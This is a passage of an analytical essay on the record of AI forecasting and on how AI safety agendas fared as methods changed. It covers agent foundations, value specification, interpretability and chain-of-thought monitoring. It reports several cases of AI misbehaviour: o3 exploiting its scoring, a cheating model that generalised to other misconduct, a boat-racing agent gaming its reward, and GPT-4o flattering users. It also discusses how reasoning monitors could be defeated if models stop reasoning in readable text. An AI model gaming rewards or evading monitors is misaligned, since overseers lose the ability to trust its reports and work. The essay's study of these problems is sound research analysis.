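Experts' recollections also make their record harder to judge. Gwern describes how researchers scoffed at GPT-3 and, within half a year, were "scrambling to pontificate" about how they had predicted it all along. A fuller record of an expert's predictions usually includes both successes and failures. Hinton, for example, was right about backpropagation but wrong about layer-by-layer training, and his capsule networks have not replaced convolutional ones.

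Credentials are not a reliable guide to whose forecast will be right. Armstrong and colleagues compare the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 with *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 attack on the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The Dartmouth organisers had as much expertise as anyone. They divided the problem into sensible parts and thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of them in a summer. Dreyfus had no background in AI, yet he correctly predicted that early successes would stall, and he explained why ambiguity in language would cause trouble. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable reader at the time would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus.

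Their verdict is now dated. In 2014 they could write that nobody had completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which included making machines use language. Language models now use it fluently, and they run on the digital computers that Dreyfus thought should give way to some other kind of machine. The Dartmouth group was right that machines could do it, though too optimistic about how soon. Dreyfus was right about the next few decades but wrong about the limit, so which of them looks like the better forecaster depends on when their predictions are judged.

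In Tetlock's study, the best predictor of accuracy was how people thought. Those he called foxes drew on many kinds of evidence and often said "maybe". The others, whom he called hedgehogs, applied one big idea everywhere and were much more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the rule of predicting more of the same, while the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

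AI is an awkward exception, because the scaling hypothesis is one big idea, and after 2020 it did better than the more hedged views of most specialists. In its account of Tetlock's work, the Long Now Foundation (2007) notes that hedgehogs, the forecasters who rely on one big idea, occasionally get the most distant predictions right, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, but also get many wrong, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000. Judging whether scaling was a lucky hit of this kind would require counting everyone who was equally sure of some other single idea, including Lenat.

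### Why the errors happen, and whether they will continue

The second premise depends on why experts made these mistakes. Four causes account for much of the record.

**Researchers compare methods at the scales available to them.** The simplest of Banko and Brill's methods was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. Steinhardt (2022) points out in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that neural networks tend to lose to simpler algorithms when data and compute are scarce but do far better when they are plentiful. Researchers who preferred support vector machines in 2000 had therefore mostly read their results correctly. Small-scale tests can also give good ideas a bad reputation. Gwern found it painful to reread old papers that had the right idea, training one model on several kinds of data, but too little data and compute to make it work. Their approach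 soon lost to an adjusted convolutional network.

**Researchers forecast the success of their own approach.** Lenat expected Cyc to be learning mostly by itself by the end of 1994. Such forecasts may be sincere, since people tend to work on a method because they already believe in it. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that specialists also have career reasons to exaggerate the value of what their profession knows.

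Forecasters also grade their own predictions generously. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, published a book of predictions in 1999, including many for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge whether each had come true by 2011. About 42% of the judgments were "true" or "weakly true", which is impressive for specific claims made ten years ahead. But Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 or 127 out of 147 in reviews he had commissioned.

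**Readers mistake a current failure for a permanent limit.** Marcus did this with the networks of 2018, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) shows how the research literature encourages this mistake. One of Marcus's examples was a reading test to which researchers had added misleading sentences for a 2017 study. The best system in that study scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on the two versions of the test. A 2019 model scored 69 and 77, but a prize-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

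Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed trained language models. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was almost three years. The delay mattered because BERT did slightly worse than chance on a set of pronoun puzzles like Lenat's, while DeBERTa, a newer model of very similar design, solved 96% of them. Anyone reviewing the literature would have seen the successes of new models next to the failures of old ones.

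Reported failures also go out of date faster than reported successes, because developers work to preserve a model's strengths in the next version but not its mistakes.

**Public caution leads researchers to understate results.** Bowman calls this underclaiming and sees it partly as a reaction to hype. Bender and Koller's argument was about whether a system trained only on text has access to meaning, but Bowman found later papers citing it as if it had measured how badly particular models performed. Other papers relied on test sets that excluded every question a certain model got right, so that model scores zero however capable it is. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions.

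Bowman expects that stressing AI's weaknesses will backfire, even if some researchers hope it will discourage harmful uses. A company that sees a system working well will stop believing researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings, for example about racial bias. Bowman thinks hype is harmful too, and suggests that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

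These causes seem to persist, though the field may have learned from them. AI companies now test a method at several sizes and extrapolate, which is much safer than testing it at one. When Bowman repeated the count for a conference in late 2021, the median delay had fallen to two years. But Kaplan's team also tested several sizes and still misjudged the best size for a model, and most academics cannot afford large runs. Self-interest has probably grown, since LeCun and Silver now run companies founded on the methods they expect to win, and Amodei runs one that depends on scaling.

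Experts are likely to improve at predictions when they get feedback on them. According to a list that Armstrong and colleagues reproduce, experts in any field judge well on repeated tasks that they can break into parts and that give quick feedback, and badly on unique problems where feedback comes late or never. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are among the best-calibrated professionals studied. An engineer who predicts a model's final loss from smaller runs learns the answer when training ends, and can then do better with the next model. Someone who predicts which architecture will dominate in 2040 has to wait 14 years for a single answer. The second premise is therefore much stronger for long-range claims than for short-range ones.

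### Whether capability forecasts depend on ingredients

A critic of the third premise could say that people can forecast a test score without a theory of what produces it. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted the best FrontierMath score as of the end of 2025 almost exactly, and they could have done so by extending a line on a graph.

This works while the main source of progress stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", progress that comes from applying more effort and resources to a problem, from "insight", which requires new and unexpected ideas. Grind is fairly predictable, and their main example is Moore's law. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In 2014 they asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians would settle it. If AI helps to settle a problem like this, the date will depend partly on how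 quickly AI improves, so forecasting it could require a judgment about what drives AI progress, including which training methods teach a model to reason.

The longer the forecast, the more these judgments matter. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that some new ingredient becomes the main source of progress. The chance of at least one such change in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.15)ᵀ,

which is 15% for one year, 39% for three years and 80% for ten. The 15% is only an illustration, but the pattern is the same for any constant yearly chance. Tetlock and colleagues use this formula to test whether forecasters reason consistently, and cite research showing that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up. A forecaster can probably ignore ingredients for next year's scores. A ten-year forecast contains a judgment about them even if the forecaster never mentions it.

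### What could replace expert judgment

If experts deserve less weight, something else has to receive more. The simplest candidate is to extend the current trend, which beat the average expert in Tetlock's study and most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues that relying on this alone is self-defeating, because one of the trends in AI is that trends break. He lists four breaks:

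- Cheap storage made learning from data practical in about 1995.
- Faster hardware did the same for deep networks in about 2015.
- In 2020 GPT-3 turned out to pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so.
- In 2021 researchers described "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples within 1,000 steps of training but suddenly starts to solve new ones after about 100,000.

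Steinhardt admits that the list may favour recent and striking cases, and four events are too few to show that breaks are becoming more frequent. But in January 2022 he offered to bet that there would be more breaks, and he would probably have won, because reasoning models arrived in 2024.

The accuracy of a forecast that extends a trend depends heavily on which trend is chosen. Someone who extended the slow fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss from 2022 to 2024 would have expected slow progress and missed the effect of reinforcement learning. Someone who extended Epoch AI's capabilities index would have done better, because the index measures results and so includes gains from any ingredient, which means its trend can continue when the ingredients change. That forecast would still have been too low by nearly half, because the index began to rise almost twice as fast, and the earlier trend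 gave no sign of this.

Another option is to combine many people's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, used this approach to win a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. As AI Impacts explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were mostly about geopolitics and covered events between a month and a year ahead. The project's success is therefore only weak evidence about ten-year forecasts of technology.

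Averaging helps because random errors cancel out, but shared errors remain. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this is about three. A change of ingredient that nobody expects produces exactly this kind of shared error. In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters' median was too low on all four of the AI results discussed earlier, and adding more superforecasters would not have helped. Tetlock and colleagues describe more elaborate ways to combine forecasts when people hold different pieces of information, but these can't supply a piece that everyone lacks.

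Explicit models have a better record than intuition. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that experts are often better at building a model than at making the forecast themselves, and formal statistical models beat every group of people in Tetlock's study. A model also shows which assumption to change when something new happens. But its forecast is only as reliable as its inputs. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date in Cotra's model to about 2090, and their figures for spending were badly wrong. Gardner and Tetlock warn that even the most sophisticated models can fail after working well for a time.

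Steinhardt's own advice, in a series of essays called *More Is Different for AI*, is to combine trends with other starting points, which he calls anchors. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022), he describes three:

1. Current systems, which are the best starting point but leave out abilities that appear only at larger scale.
2. Humans, who show what current systems still lack. This invites people to imagine that machines are more like us than they are, and Steinhardt calls the record of such reasoning "mixed at best".
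3. An ideal optimizer, an imaginary system that pursues its goal perfectly. This can reveal problems that no current system has, but it ignores nearly everything known about how neural networks learn.

Steinhardt guesses that most machine learning researchers give data 95% of the weight in their predictions and philosophical argument 5%. He recommends a more equal split, and himself gives data 70% and philosophical argument 30%. A reader objected that all his evidence for sudden changes came from data, and that he had given no example of philosophical argument predicting better. Steinhardt answered that he was claiming only that the two had different strengths, not that philosophical argument was superior.

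Bender and Koller's octopus and LeCun's moving table support the objection, since both were thought experiments that led to failed forecasts. Steinhardt himself says that thought experiments tend to get the details wrong. Early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, while he expected many systems of varying ability. Because thought experiments need not assume any particular method, they can remain useful when the main driver of AI progress changes, but they can't predict when a development will arrive.

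None of these substitutes can predict a change in what drives AI progress. Forecasters can sensibly start from a trend in results and widen the range of outcomes as the forecast gets longer. They can also ask experts which possible new drivers are being tested, since experts are much better placed to list the candidates than to predict which will succeed.

### Which expert claims deserve more weight

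Experts deserve the most trust when they report a measurement or extend one a short way. For example, they might report the best current model's score on a named test, predict the loss of a larger run of the same recipe, or estimate roughly where a benchmark will stand in a year. Their doubts about a new method also deserve weight, because most new methods fail, as Narang's team found with modifications to the transformer. Admissions against the speaker's interest deserve weight too, such as Bengio's conclusion that the pre-training he had championed mattered less when labels were plentiful.

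A claim about a limit is more credible when it comes with a mechanism and a test. Researchers had a specific reason to expect a fixed-size memory to lose exact details, and pure Mamba models did have trouble finding a number in a phone book. But a mechanism isn't enough if it rests on a doubtful assumption, as LeCun's formula for accumulating errors did.

Claims that AI cannot do something without a new ingredient deserve much less weight when the only evidence is that current models fail at it. The same goes for rankings of methods compared at a single size, and for researchers' forecasts that their own method will replace the rest. Claims that more of an existing ingredient will be enough also deserve little weight if they give no amount or deadline, even when they come from people whose predictions have fared well over the last decade. Dates for human-level AI, whether early or late, deserve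 among the least weight. An expert who says it is twenty years away may have good reasons, but more than a third of the dated predictions made from 1950 to 2012 also put it roughly twenty years away.

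## How safety approaches fared when the ingredients changed

Methods for controlling an AI system depend on how the system works, so safety researchers who start developing them years in advance have to rely on forecasts about which ingredients developers will use, even if they don't trust those forecasts. A proof about a program's goals is of little use if nobody wrote those goals into it, and people can check a model's written reasoning only if it reasons in writing.

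### A few deep insights or many small ones

On their shared blog in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange along with later material. "Foom" was their word for a fast, local jump in one AI's abilities.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, by which he meant the general design of a mind, and that architecture was "mostly about deep insights". He thought a program that passed a certain level could redesign itself and get far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks. If its builders understood it only shallowly, its values would drift as it rewrote itself and then become fixed. To make it safe, they would need enough insight to guarantee its values through a billion successive modifications. If he was right,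 theory had to come first, and a small, careful team could do the work.

Hanson responded by citing Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never gained a large lead over others and lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. In 2011 he added that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from accumulated knowledge and computing power. He advised people who feared a single dominant project to encourage whatever narrows the gap between competitors, such as shared standards.

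A forum post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, later went through the debate and scored the predictions that events had tested.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of scanned brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI projects find it easy to use one another's results? | No, because their designs differed too much | Yes, because designs would converge | Hanson |
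| How much did computing power matter? | Less than algorithms; a 1996 desktop might be able to run a human-level mind | A great deal | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | Much less than people thought | Yes | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because both men can point to a famous system. Yudkowsky cited the Go program that played better because it learned without human games. Hanson can point to language models, which are far more general and learn from a large share of everything people have written. Knowledge turned out to matter as much as he thought, but a fairly simple network absorbed it from ordinary writing. Hanson had expected machines to use Cyc's hand-written facts well before they could use such writing, and he called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

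The post also sides with Hanson that progress comes from many insights rather than a few, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a collection of small improvements on GPT-3. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues complicate this verdict, because most of the algorithmic gain they could explain came from what looks like two big insights, the transformer and Chinchilla's division of compute. However, both helped mainly in large training runs and spread quickly because their inventors published them, which fits poorly with the idea of progress coming from a small team in a basement.

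The main question is still unsettled: whether an AI that improves itself will leap ahead of everyone else. That worry therefore remains. The plan based on it was for a few theorists to work out a safe design before anyone else had a working one, but companies have since trained capable systems without a theory of how to design them safely.

### Agents designed from first principles

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI (2024), he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematics.

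*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explained the programme by comparing it to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but from Shannon's description a programmer can know what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

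One of their problems concerns a program that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard reasoning about causes treats the other player's choice as fixed, so defecting always gains a point, and both programs end up with 1. But identical programs must choose the same thing, so each would get 2 by cooperating, and a good theory of decisions should recommend that. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that nobody could say precisely what counts as a copy, for example whether a program still counts if it is written in a different programming language or matches the first only 98% of the time.

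Other problems were closer to ordinary engineering. One was how to write a goal about diamonds for a program whose model of physics may change. Another was how to give an agent goals that lead it to shut down when someone presses a button, but not to press the button itself or stop others from pressing it.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that such theory was necessary for safety, not that companies would build AI from it. They wrote that poorly understood shortcuts might well produce superintelligence, but that the result was unlikely to be aligned. Their claim remains unsettled because nobody has built a superintelligence, with or without the theory. They also hoped that developers would be able to use the theory once it existed, and that hope depended on what AI would be built from. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* explains that the work was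 so abstract because little was known about how advanced systems would be designed.

Developers then built systems whose goals and decision procedures nobody wrote. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights set during training, so engineers can't insert a better theory of decisions into a line of code. MIRI's researchers made mathematical progress, including a 2016 account of how to assign probabilities to unproved theorems, but companies have not visibly used this work in training their models.

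MIRI changed its approach several times. Taylor (2016) set out eight research areas aimed at advanced machine learning systems. From 2017 the institute put most of its effort into new research that involved more engineering, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was describing this later work, though people sometimes apply the remark to the 2014 agenda. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff think that dangerous AI might need few or no new algorithms. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed with the change and thought research was still what the institute could do best.

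The agenda's questions have lasted better than its methods. In the agenda, a "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Anthropic still discusses corrigibility by name in its published guidelines for Claude.

### Whether language models solved the problem of specifying values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed an agent that maximises a utility function, a formula that gives every possible world a number. He imagined a programmer who wants such an agent to promote happiness. The programmer would need to write code that gives happier worlds higher numbers, but programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. Any definition would have to be built from basic operations on memory, and a small mistake could be disastrous if a very capable agent followed the definition exactly.

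Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI might learn values from examples instead, but saw a similar danger. If the training examples label happy people "good" and suffering people "bad", the simplest rule that fits those labels might favour human-shaped dolls that mimic happiness.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of making AI ethical. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, he objected to the belief that intelligence is fairly easy to achieve while an ethical point of view is really hard, and compared Bostrom's reasoning to old arguments that a machine could not think because it only manipulates registers. Davis suggested telling the AI to avoid anything that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, since it would have read everything they wrote. His assumption that an AI would have read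 so much human writing was a good guess about the ingredients, though no program at the time could have followed his instruction.

By 2023 language models could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's staff should therefore think alignment easier than they had thought before. His argument separates two problems:

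1. Someone has to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person would.
2. Someone has to make an AI care about maximising that function.

Barnett said that MIRI had presented both as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett wrote that GPT-4 would not make that mistake, and that people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a readable answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

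MIRI's researchers replied that getting an AI to understand the intended goals had never been the hard part. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 text supports that reply. They wrote that an AI clever enough to work out those goals would still need to be built to pursue them, and compared it to people, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

Soares added that answering dilemmas is a weak test, because a description of what is good has to hold up when a powerful system searches for whatever satisfies it best, and people's everyday answers do not contain such a description. Another reply was that telling the AI to phone a random number and ask whoever answers would also specify values, but would obviously not solve alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas the language model could be part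 of the AI and keep track of its plans as it makes them.

The history partly supports both sides. MIRI did say that an AI might understand values without caring about them, but it also spent years on the difficulty of writing values down. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, which would be too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a remark that taking control of the Earth's future would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early.

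The forecast about ingredients therefore failed, and the part of the agenda that depended on it no longer applies. Few people now work on writing a definition of happiness in code. There is direct evidence that the other part still applies. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 raised its scores on some programming tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR's staff asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, it answered no every time.

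### Concrete problems and existing methods

Two proposals from 2016 took the machine learning of the time as their starting point. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues listed five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (side effects).
- It might cover a mess so that its camera no longer detects it (reward hacking).
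- People may not have time to check everything it does (scalable oversight).
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It might take habits it learned in an office into a factory (a change of surroundings).

The list assumed that advanced AI would be an agent that acts in the world and learns from reward. OpenAI gave a good example that December, when it described a program it had rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game. OpenAI expected the program to finish the race, but it drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and scored about 20% more than human players.

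GPT-3 learned by predicting text and took no actions, so problems such as knocking over a vase or exploring unsafely did not arise. For a few years, much of the list of safety problems seemed to apply to a different kind of AI.

Reward hacking returned when developers began training language models to earn rewards. A chatbot trained on people's ratings can earn a good rating by flattering the rater, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Reward hacking became more prominent as developers moved to large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. METR found it in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, where the model could usually see how its work would be scored, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger and more varied set.

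Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating but the unrelated misbehavior was largely prevented. Nobody in 2016 had proposed this remedy, which makes sense only for a model that has learned from human writing what cheating means. Cheating remained a problem after the ingredients changed, but some of the best solutions now depend on ingredients missing from the original list.

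That November, Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, argued more generally that developers might reach human-level AI with "prosaic" methods, meaning neural networks and reinforcement learning without any new idea about how intelligence works. He suggested that a large network might replicate quick human judgments, and that adding memory and attention and training the whole system with reinforcement learning might produce the remaining abilities.

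Christiano thought this outcome was likely enough to prepare for, though he didn't claim it was the most likely one. It was also much easier to prepare for than an unknown design, because researchers could run experiments immediately. Having the finished AI would speed up the work, but he didn't think it would change the basic problem. If alignment turned out to be impossible with such methods, it would also help to know that early.

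His forecast has done better than any other in this group. He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from about 900 human judgments of which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI used the same idea to train InstructGPT, and developers have trained most chatbots since with some version of it.

Commercial use doesn't prove safety, though. People can compare two backflips at a glance, but they have trouble comparing two long proofs or two versions of a large program. Christiano and others proposed ways to extend human judgment, such as having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, but researchers have tested these much less. A critic at MIRI could add that success on today's models is little evidence that an approach will work on systems much smarter than people. Nothing so far has tested that objection.

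### Explaining networks or monitoring them

Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a trained network. The ambitious version of this work aims to explain the whole network, so that someone could check it for dangerous goals as an engineer checks a design. It assumes that networks divide into parts people can understand, and that researchers can find nearly all of those parts before the most dangerous systems arrive.

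The first assumption has some support. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of "features" from a Claude model. These were patterns of internal activity that corresponded to topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. But the features did not fully explain the model, and they were less useful than researchers had hoped. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler method did better on one practical task, detecting harmful requests.

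Neel Nanda, who leads that team, described its change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses tasks that relate to a safety problem and can be tested on current models, then uses whichever method works. One case that persuaded him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, which affects how far the test results can be trusted. The researchers could investigate this without a complete explanation of the model.

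Anthropic's own interpretability team moved the same way in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic describes one such method, the natural language autoencoder, in which Claude learns to put its internal numbers into words. An autoencoder compresses something and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, in this case a piece of text. If the numbers can be rebuilt from the text, the text must contain much of their information, though a reader could still misunderstand it.

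Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools like these on its working models. Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. This also partly shows how interpretability is progressing towards the target that Amodei, the company's chief executive, set in April 2025, which was to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The practical approach also relies on a forecast that today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for its tools to carry over, or that researchers can adapt the tools in time. Methods that can read any network's internal activity should still work fairly well if the architecture changes. Detailed accounts of how attention layers copy information may not apply to a model like Kimi K3, in which three quarters of the layers use a different mechanism. Fully explaining how a network works would be valuable for any architecture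 if researchers ever managed it, so a team that expects plenty of time could still reasonably choose that goal.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models gave safety researchers a tool they had not planned for. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and more than 40 co-authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. A person or a second model can check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat.

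Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. On hard problems, a transformer has to write down its steps to follow a long chain of reasoning. On easier problems, models often write down their reasoning anyway because they learned from human writing. The architecture therefore accounts for readable reasoning only when a task is hard enough.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Further reinforcement learning could make the reasoning harder to follow, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is clear. DeepSeek had already seen its R1-Zero model mix languages in its reasoning, and found that rewarding the use of a single language slightly lowered performance. A new architecture could also let models reason without writing it out. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked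 developers to measure how well people can monitor each model and to consider the result when deciding how to train the next one.

Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. But in December 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that monitors that could see the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. They also found little sign that the reinforcement learning then in use had made monitoring harder.

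The best-known forecast that models would stop reasoning in readable text is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, a leading company's models stop relying on text in March 2027 and pass their internal numbers directly from one step to the next. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese".

Their reason is that a token can pass on very little of the model's internal state. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the internal state the model uses to choose it consists of thousands of numbers. Meta's researchers had shown in late 2024 that a small model could reason by feeding such numbers back into itself.

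The scenario also explains that companies had not adopted the method because it would slow training. As in recurrent networks, each step would have to wait for the one before. The scenario's guess was that by April 2027 better techniques would make the method worthwhile, and developers would be spending more of their compute after pre-training, where models already generate text one step at a time.

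As of early December 2026, the forecast is not yet due. The openly described models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, still reason in text. The leading American companies do not publish their architectures, so outsiders can't be sure whether their models do too. If nothing changes by the end of March 2027, the scenario will be wrong about the date but, as with the gelato bet, could still be right about the direction. The scenario includes no separate probability for this step, so it won't have a Brier score.

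### Which safety problems shrink as models improve

Some safety problems may need no special approach because they lessen as models improve. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested which ones by calculating how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with general capability. They measured capability by combining several general benchmarks into one score for each of dozens of language models.

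Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. A test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and a test of moral judgment each correlated with capability at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. A developer could raise either score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title "Safetywashing" refers to. Resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave had little relation to capability. Knowledge that could help someone build weapons became a bigger problem as models improved.

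Whether a property follows capability can depend on how researchers measure it. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Suppose one model answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time, while another answers "90%" and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09 (lower is better), because the Brier score also depends on how much the model knows. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score followed capability very closely, while a measure of calibration alone did not.

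They advised safety researchers to concentrate on properties that do not improve with capability. This is a sensible default, but the correlations were measured on models from 2024 and earlier, most of them trained in similar ways, so a new training method could change the correlations. They also don't show that capability caused the improvement, since the companies with the best models may also do the most safety training. The result on moral judgment fits Barnett's observation that models learn what people value as they improve, but it doesn't show whether models act on those values.

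Research on measurable problems may also come to require little human effort. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the best method for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Each failure had a score that the agents could try to improve. Models have been much weaker where no score exists, as in the TASTE comparisons of research proposals.

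If this continues, human work will be most useful on failures that nobody yet knows how to measure. Soares and Fallenstein had reached a similar conclusion from a different forecast. They chose to work on problems that people could not safely delegate to machines, and expected machines to do much of the rest.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Someone choosing between approaches can list the kinds of system that developers might build, and give each a probability and each approach a value if that system arrives. The expected value of an approach is then

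V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … ,

where p is the probability of each kind of system and v is the approach's value for it.

Suppose that monitoring models' written reasoning is worth 10 if the reasoning stays readable and nothing if it doesn't, while another approach, such as testing models' behaviour from the outside, is worth 4 either way. If p is the probability that reasoning stays readable, monitoring has an expected value of 10p, so it is the better choice when p is above 40%. At 60% its expected value is 6, and at 30% it is 3.

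The exact probability is worth arguing about only when the plausible values lie on both sides of the break-even point. In this calculation, discounting an expert's 90% to 65% leaves the choice the same, but discounting 50% to 35% changes it.

The 2014 agenda's argument for doing this work was incomplete. Under the heading "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", Soares and Fallenstein answered that the work did not have to be certain to help, and that it was wiser to start early than to look for all the theory at the last minute. This is true, but it shows only that the work has some expected value. A researcher also needs to know whether other work has more. Suppose the theory would be worth 60 if it were relevant, and the alternative has an expected value of 4. The theory's expected value is 3 if its chance of being relevant is 5%, and 6 if the chance is 10%, so it is the better choice only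 in the second case. The case for the agenda therefore depended on how valuable the theory would be and how likely developers were to use it, and both were hard to estimate.

A whole field doesn't have to put everyone on one approach. The first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the next few, so suppose that an approach's value grows with the square root of the share of researchers who work on it. With a share x on reading reasoning, the total is

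10p√x + 4√(1 − x),

which is highest when x/(1 − x) = (10p/4)². At the break-even probability of 40%, half the researchers should work on each. At 60% the best share for reading reasoning is 69%, and at 30% it is still 36%. An error in the forecast then moves some people from one approach to the other, whereas a field that put everyone on the favourite could lose everything. The square root is only an assumption, and the argument is weaker for projects that need a large team before they produce anything.

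Researchers can also switch approaches. Experiments on Christiano's approach gave results within months, so he could have dropped it early if it had failed. Watching for a change in how models reason is useful partly because researchers could move to another approach when it comes. This favours methods that are quick to test and skills that transfer over plans that become useful only after ten years of work on one kind of system.

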